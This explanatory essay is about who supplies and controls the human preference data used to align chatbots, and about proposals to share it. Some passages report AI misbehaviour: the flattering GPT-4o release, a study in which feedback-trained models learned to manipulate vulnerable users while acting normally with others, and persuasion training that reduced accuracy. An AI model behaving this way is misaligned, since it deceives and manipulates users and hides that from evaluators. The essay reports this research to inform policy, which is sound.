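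A generally helpful model can still be a poor fit for particular groups, such as pensioners in Poland or nurses in Nigeria. AI feedback is a weaker substitute for human feedback when the aim is to fit such groups, because a model's judgements resemble some people's more than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models' decisions about offensive content with those of people from ten demographic groups. With three of the four datasets used to build the models' profiles, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. With the fourth, the closest group varied from model to model. A developer who uses AI feedback to represent a public therefore has to check it against the judgements of people from that public.

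PRISM examined how much people differ. Participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose the topics, though the researchers asked them to discuss their values or controversial subjects in some conversations. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to a survey of the participant's background and beliefs, information that a forum vote lacks.

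The ranking of models in PRISM depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in the US. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven among those in Africa. OpenAI's models also ranked much lower than on Chatbot Arena, while some open models ranked higher. This may be partly because Arena's visitors ask more about code. Replies in PRISM were limited to about 50 words, so the study can't show how people judge long answers.

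Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In the US data, a panel of 100 men tended to choose a model that suited the whole population less well than one chosen by a representative panel. A panel of 100 white people did slightly better than a representative panel for the whole population, but worse for people who weren't white. Panels of ten were more likely than panels of 100 to pick a model that people disliked. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if participants chose at random.

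PRISM shows that this kind of knowledge doesn't require a platform. Participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes' work, so pay for all 1,500 came to roughly £16,000. Staff, software and recruitment cost extra, but a university or a city government could afford a similar study. The sample was limited to English speakers on a site for paid research and had too many white, Western and educated people. A popular chatbot reaches many more kinds of people, but only some users choose to react, so their reactions don't necessarily represent the public either.

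What preference data can teach a model also depends on the answers people can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced another open dataset, Community Alignment, after finding that standard ways of collecting preferences can't teach a model certain preferences at all. The paper compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found that the models' answers varied much less than the people's preferences. If a chatbot offers two versions of the same cautious advice, someone who wants a blunt reply or a religious one can't vote for it. A firm could collect billions of reactions this way without learning about such preferences, while an outsider with a small budget could learn about them by writing more varied answers.

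Knowing who the raters are can also help predict their judgements. An earlier study found that adding single traits, such as age or gender, didn't improve predictions of how people would label toxic comments. Using the same data, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits did. This gives researchers a reason to collect background details with people's consent, and platforms a reason to infer them from users' behaviour, which would be much more intrusive.

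### Who decides how to combine the ratings

A model's behavior depends on who rates the answers and also on how the developer uses the ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both effects in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

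Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap was 4.7 points between white and Black raters and 3.4 points between women and men. These scores covered only toxicity or emotional awareness, so they don't show that one group has better values than another. Members of the same group also often disagreed, so a model trained on women's ratings would still not reflect many women's preferences. Agreement on toxicity within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

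The technical choices had larger effects. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a choice between two options. The study used only prompts related to gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But they suggest that thumbs buttons and vote totals may be less effective training data, because a thumbs button offers only two options and a total hides how divided the voters were.

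The developer, not the raters, decides whether to average people's tastes, follow the majority or let each group have its own version, and it would still do so even if it shared its data with everyone. PRISM's participants disagreed even about how important it is for an AI to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, with answers spread widely on both sides.

A few firms decide how the most popular chatbots behave, mainly because they own those chatbots. A health service could use a few thousand careful ratings to adapt an open model to its patients, though it couldn't change what ChatGPT tells them at home. Sharing preference data would help the service build an alternative, but OpenAI would still decide whose preferences ChatGPT follows.

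### Would wider access be good?

Reactions show what people like, and a developer can use that knowledge to serve or exploit them. Kirk and colleagues warn that people's preferences may conflict with their interests, for example when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite having enormous amounts of data, several teams of testers and a reputation to protect. A smaller developer with the same ratings and fewer checks could easily do worse.

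In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Real users are more complicated, but the result is worrying because an average rating or a small test would probably miss this manipulation.

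Political persuasion carries a similar risk. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Additional training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the methods that increased it tended to make the models less accurate. The researchers needed data on what changed people's minds, which is more specific than a record of likes. Chat logs with reactions could still help a campaign learn which arguments people welcome.

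Concentration is still risky because the firms with the most reactions also have the strongest commercial reasons to maximise approval and time spent, and outsiders can't see when they do. If researchers could have studied a sample of GPT-4o's ratings before OpenAI released the update, they might have noticed that users were rewarding flattery. They wouldn't have needed users' names or the right to train a model on the data. Access for checking is therefore easier to justify than access for training, since it can expose manipulation without giving many more companies the means to manipulate users.

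## Ways to share control of preference data

Researchers, publishers and lawmakers have devised several ways to reduce big companies' control of preference data. Some make data available for anyone to use, while others would make developers bargain for it or use European law to open companies' records. They were mostly designed for posts, searches or conversations, so some work poorly for votes and ratings.

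### Open collections

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, ran a website called OpenAssistant where some volunteers wrote questions and others wrote the assistant's replies. Volunteers then rated and ranked the replies. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023), the first release held 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 people. If ChatGPT's users react as often as Meta AI's users send hearts, they would produce as many reactions as OpenAssistant had ratings in about four hours.

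Consent was about as strong as it can be, because people joined to create training data. Anyone can train a model on the data, even commercially. The organisers wrote the guidelines and volunteers checked one another's messages, which limited the damage one careless or hostile person could do. But 89% of the contributors who answered a survey were men, and their median age was 26. The rankings also compare replies written by people, so they can't reveal the faults of a particular model. The last release covers messages up to November 2023, when collection ended.

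*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that people could use for free in return for sharing their conversations. It ran on OpenAI's models, and the researchers covered the cost. Visitors had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their chats. The first release of the dataset had a million conversations, and a 2025 release brought the total to about 4.8 million, of which anyone can download about 3.2 million. The dataset has no votes, so a developer has to look for implicit feedback in users' follow-up remarks, as Liu, Zhang and Choi did. The developer may also have to consider OpenAI's ban on using its models' answers to build competitors.

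Visitors may not have thought about everything they were agreeing to publish. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of WildChat's translation requests. People who paste in a letter to translate can easily forget that it has names in it, and the other people named never agreed to its publication.

*The Future of Open Human Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes sustaining open collections of feedback by having communities use specialised models, for example for their own language or profession. Their feedback would go into a common pool and also improve the model they use, so contributors would benefit directly. One part of the plan, a browser extension called ShareLM, already lets people rate their chats with commercial chatbots and donate them. The hard part is persuading people to use the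 specialised models when ChatGPT is so easy to access.

### A public data trust

A data trust is a legal body whose trustees manage data on other people's behalf. Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust that would gather training data and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. A board drawn from many parts of society would negotiate the terms, which could include audits or limits on how a developer releases its model. The royalties could fund grants to artists, for example.

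The trust's scrapers could collect public votes and likes. For paid comparisons, the trust would work with annotators' collectives and with platforms such as Surge and Upwork, which would let each worker add their judgements to the trust. Platforms might refuse for fear of losing business, so a government might have to require them all to offer the option. A developer that paid for comparisons would normally expect to keep them to itself, and the proposal doesn't say what would happen to its rights.

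The trust could also ask people to transfer the data that technology companies hold about them, which would presumably include their thumbs ratings. Chan and colleagues expect that few would bother, and suggest that the government could order the transfer instead. They defend this partly by arguing that many users never gave the platforms meaningful consent either. That is a good argument against the platforms' control, but the government would still be transferring people's data without their consent.

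The trust would have little bargaining power if developers could secretly use other data. Chan and colleagues suggest planting hidden questions and answers in the trust's data so that models trained on it could be detected. They also suggest rerunning parts of the training from saved copies of the model. They admit it is unclear whether any planting method would meet all their requirements, and the checks would be expensive. Companies might also gain control of the board, or a government might use it to suppress awkward facts.

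They also warned in 2023 that the trust would lose power as models learned to generate their own training data, and recommended setting it up early. No country did, and AI feedback now supplies most of the judgements in many large preference datasets. A trust founded today could still offer scarce data, such as careful ratings from a representative sample of the public, but refusing to license it probably wouldn't delay a large developer's training.

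### Collective licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets a website state in its robots.txt file how AI developers may use its pages and what they must pay. It launched in September 2025 with Reddit, Yahoo and Medium among its backers. A non-profit collective negotiates for many sites at once, so that small publishers don't have to negotiate their own deals.

Yahoo became the collective's first licensee in November 2026. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue, and that the collective is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective. RSL can express terms for training, but this deal covers using pages to answer questions in Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content the product uses and whether it credits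 the publisher, according to an extract quoted in a Nieman Lab post of the same title (Deck, 2026).

A site could write RSL terms that mention votes, but if nobody owns the votes, it would have trouble enforcing those terms except perhaps through contract law. RSL's payment formula doesn't suit votes either. An AI search engine may quote and link to a comment, but its operator has no reason to credit the 40 people who upvoted it, even if the engine chose the comment because of their votes.

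Users have no guaranteed share of the money. The collective pays publishers, and a forum would decide whether to pass anything on. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the same problem for professional authors, whose publishers often hold the rights. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI companies and payment rights that authors would keep after signing away their copyright. Either could help people who write posts, but voters have no copyright to be paid for. Individuals can also register their wishes with the Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* campaign, which covers people's work and identity but is not, by its own account, a licensing organisation.

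The collective may become important for publishers. Guaglione cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could earn them 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from an economic model, and there is too little evidence to test it because the collective has only one licensee, whose fee is secret.

### Withholding and redirecting data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways users could put pressure on a company that depends on their data. They can stop supplying it (a data strike), supply misleading data (data poisoning) or give their data to a competitor (conscious data contribution).

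Simulations suggest that giving data to a competitor is the most promising tactic. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users* (2021), Vincent and Hecht found that, in some cases, 20% of a company's users could bring a small competitor 80% of the way to the company's best performance by giving it their data. The first data a model gets usually helps it most, so the original company would lose little if those users only withheld their data.

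Forum votes seem to follow this pattern. On tests of which answers people like, the WorldPM reward models stopped improving at about 3 million of their 15 million pairs. By that measure, a strike could remove four-fifths of the pairs without doing any harm, and a competitor with the remaining fifth would catch up. Votes kept helping on other tests, so a large strike might do some damage there. But a strike would withhold only new votes, because the platform would still have the old ones.

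Poisoning is the worst choice for votes because it would mislead other readers immediately, while any effect on a model would be uncertain and might come years later.

The closest real case to a voters' strike involved moderators. Many of Stack Exchange's volunteer moderators went on strike in June 2023 over a policy on AI-written answers. They then learned that the company had stopped publishing copies of its databases, and demanded that it resume. The company did so that month, but the success was limited because it restricted the downloads a year later. Reddit's moderators failed to stop that site's API charges in summer 2023. A voters' strike would probably achieve less, because voters are harder to organise than moderators and easier to replace.

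### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the list of these services, and they must comply by January 2027, according to its *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

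*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two kinds of access that Article 40 provides. Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and presumably their scores. For private data, such as a voting log, a national regulator must first vet the researcher and then send the platform a formal request.

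The first kind could matter soon, because Reddit's duty to share public data will begin about two months before it closes its public API. Researchers who qualify may therefore be able to collect scores after app makers and AI developers lose access, though platforms differ widely in how they handle such requests. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers, and in July 2026 accepted X's plan to comply.

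Research with private data must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and the results must be free to read, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. A university could probably train a reward model on Reddit's votes to test whether voting favours misinformation, but it couldn't use the data to build a commercial chatbot or publish a new version of SHP for anyone to train on.

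So far, the vetting process has been a bottleneck. In a 2025 survey described by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, 103 researchers planned to make 602 applications in the first year. Regulators had received only 49 by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after applications opened, according to the European Commission. None had been approved by mid-September, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, cited in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). *If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes one team that applied for TikTok data on the first possible day and waited about 80 working days to learn that it had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests.

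Approval might not settle what data researchers get. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data", and that platforms prefer to read it as anonymised totals. Under that reading, researchers studying votes would get little more than the public scores. The Commission also designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that a thumbs-down on a poem has nothing to do with search.

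If researchers overcome these obstacles, they could check things that only companies can check now. Weller mentioned that researchers had asked for the results of platforms' internal tests of new features. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o was a test of this kind.

### Google's search data under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) forces Google to share implicit feedback with competitors. This feedback covers what people search for, which results they see and what they click. *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example from Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who advised the European Commission. He searched for "grand prix attack", left a chess site after 1.5 seconds, read a Reddit thread for 38 seconds and ended on a video. A search engine can infer from this that he wanted a chess opening and found the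 first site unhelpful.

Google's first version of the scheme, launched in March 2024, was nearly useless. According to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), it included a search only if at least 30 signed-in people had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This rule removed at least 90% of distinct searches. The remaining data was 4.5 months old on average when buyers received it, and hardly anyone wanted it.

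The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* summarises the detailed rules for sharing search data that the Commission imposed on Google on 16 July 2026. Google must remove usernames, exact times, very long searches and searches containing rare words. Each remaining record must match at least 1,000 users by location, device and language. Buyers can receive data for up to five years, at a price based on Google's cost of sharing it.

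Providers of AI chatbots with search functions can apply for the search data. They may use it to choose which web pages an answer should rely on, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The measures also require a check that a buyer's model doesn't reproduce the data, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* explains.

Only fairly established companies can buy the data. A buyer needs 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years in business there or more than €50 million in investment, and it must pass an independent audit every year. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, these rules could shut out talented newcomers without money, and a price based on costs leaves Google with a strong incentive to delay, since the fees are trivial and the data helps its competitors. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, complains that nobody audits the figures Google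 reports about its own costs and filters (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). Google has until January 2027 to settle the price, so no buyer has received data under the new rules yet.

Google objects that sharing will expose people's searches "without user knowledge or consent" (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Google is right that nobody will ask users, and the filters aren't perfect, because a search made entirely of common words can still be unique. But the Commission has made identifying people much harder than in its first draft, which required groups of only 50 users. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, had warned in May that including chatbots could change both how companies reuse the data and how easily someone could identify users.

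Lawmakers could extend this duty to chatbot ratings, but the same filters would work badly. Searches are short, while people often give chatbots long and unusual instructions. A company that had to delete every long conversation and every rare word would discard most of what makes a thumbs-down informative.

### Pooling exported votes

Users can also pool their votes themselves, because privacy law lets many people export their own. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) also requires the largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, to let users transfer their data continuously to another service for free.

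The best-known attempt is a pool of Reddit users' data that Vana, a company that builds tools for selling personal data, started in 2024. Members requested their records from Reddit and uploaded them to the pool, and they could vote on who might use the data. TechCrunch reported that more than 140,000 people had joined within weeks, about 0.1% of Reddit's current daily users. Reddit banned Vana's forum on the site and accused the company of exploiting its export system.

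Reddit's exports include the member's votes, so a pool of members' exports can show how the same person voted on different comments. No licensee is known to receive such a record. But the pool also needs the text of those comments, which other people wrote, and paying members would give them a reason to upload records from fake accounts. No model is known to have learned preferences from the pooled votes.

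### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Consent | Who can use the data | Main cost | Resistance to manipulation | Model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Strong | Anyone | Volunteers' time | Fair: contributors checked one another | Allowed |
| WildChat | Fairly strong for visitors, none for people they mention | Anyone | Running a free chatbot | Weak: anyone can type anything | Allowed, though OpenAI's terms may matter |
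| Public data trust | Strong if people opt in, absent if the state orders transfers | Licensed developers | High, especially for checking compliance | Untested; the board itself is a target | Allowed for a royalty |
| Collective licensing | Publishers decide | Paying AI companies | A share of revenue | Untested; sites may chase citations | Possible, but not part of the Yahoo deal |
| Redirecting data | Strong | The chosen competitor | Organising enough people | Weak without identity checks | Allowed if the terms permit it |
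| DSA access | Regulators decide | Approved researchers | Months of paperwork | Good for detecting it, since logs show patterns | Only for research on systemic risks |
| DMA search data | Law decides | Audited search engines and chatbots | Fees and audits | Fair: Google must remove invalid traffic | Search only |
| Vote pools | Strong for voters, uncertain for authors | Whoever the members choose | Low | Weak, especially if members are paid | Allowed if the pool agrees |

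The arrangements with the strongest consent have collected the least data, partly because few people volunteer. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) will provide far more because it doesn't depend on volunteers.

### Open release and the power to withdraw

Publishing a dataset openly lets the most people use it, but contributors then can't take their data back. Suppose a nurse rates a WildChat-style chatbot's answers about a difficult shift and later realises that a colleague could recognise the story. The dataset's managers can delete the conversation from the next version, but not from copies people have already downloaded, and they can't find out who has those copies. Reddit's licensees, by contrast, have to remove posts that users delete, because Reddit knows who the licensees are and can end their access.

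Open release also removes a group's bargaining power. Contributors can't withhold data that everyone already has, and a trust can't charge royalties for it. Chan and colleagues' trust would have to treat every leak as a threat, even one to a university that could have made good use of the data. But keeping the data closed often excludes the developers who most need it, because they can't afford a licence or an audit.

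A delay before publication would help people who soon regret sharing their data. ShareLM keeps a chat on the user's computer for a time so they can delete it before anyone else sees it. Another option is to publish the ratings with ID numbers and keep the text on a server that contributors control. Researchers used to share collections of Twitter posts as ID numbers, and anyone who rebuilt a collection got only the posts that still existed. This method doesn't remove older copies, and it works only while the server stays open, as researchers who used Twitter data found when the company raised its prices.

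The choice should depend on what people rated. Open release suits ratings from volunteers who compare answers to questions written for the purpose, because they lose little privacy when their work becomes public. Ratings of private conversations are better kept where approved researchers can analyse them without downloading them, even though small developers then can't train on them.
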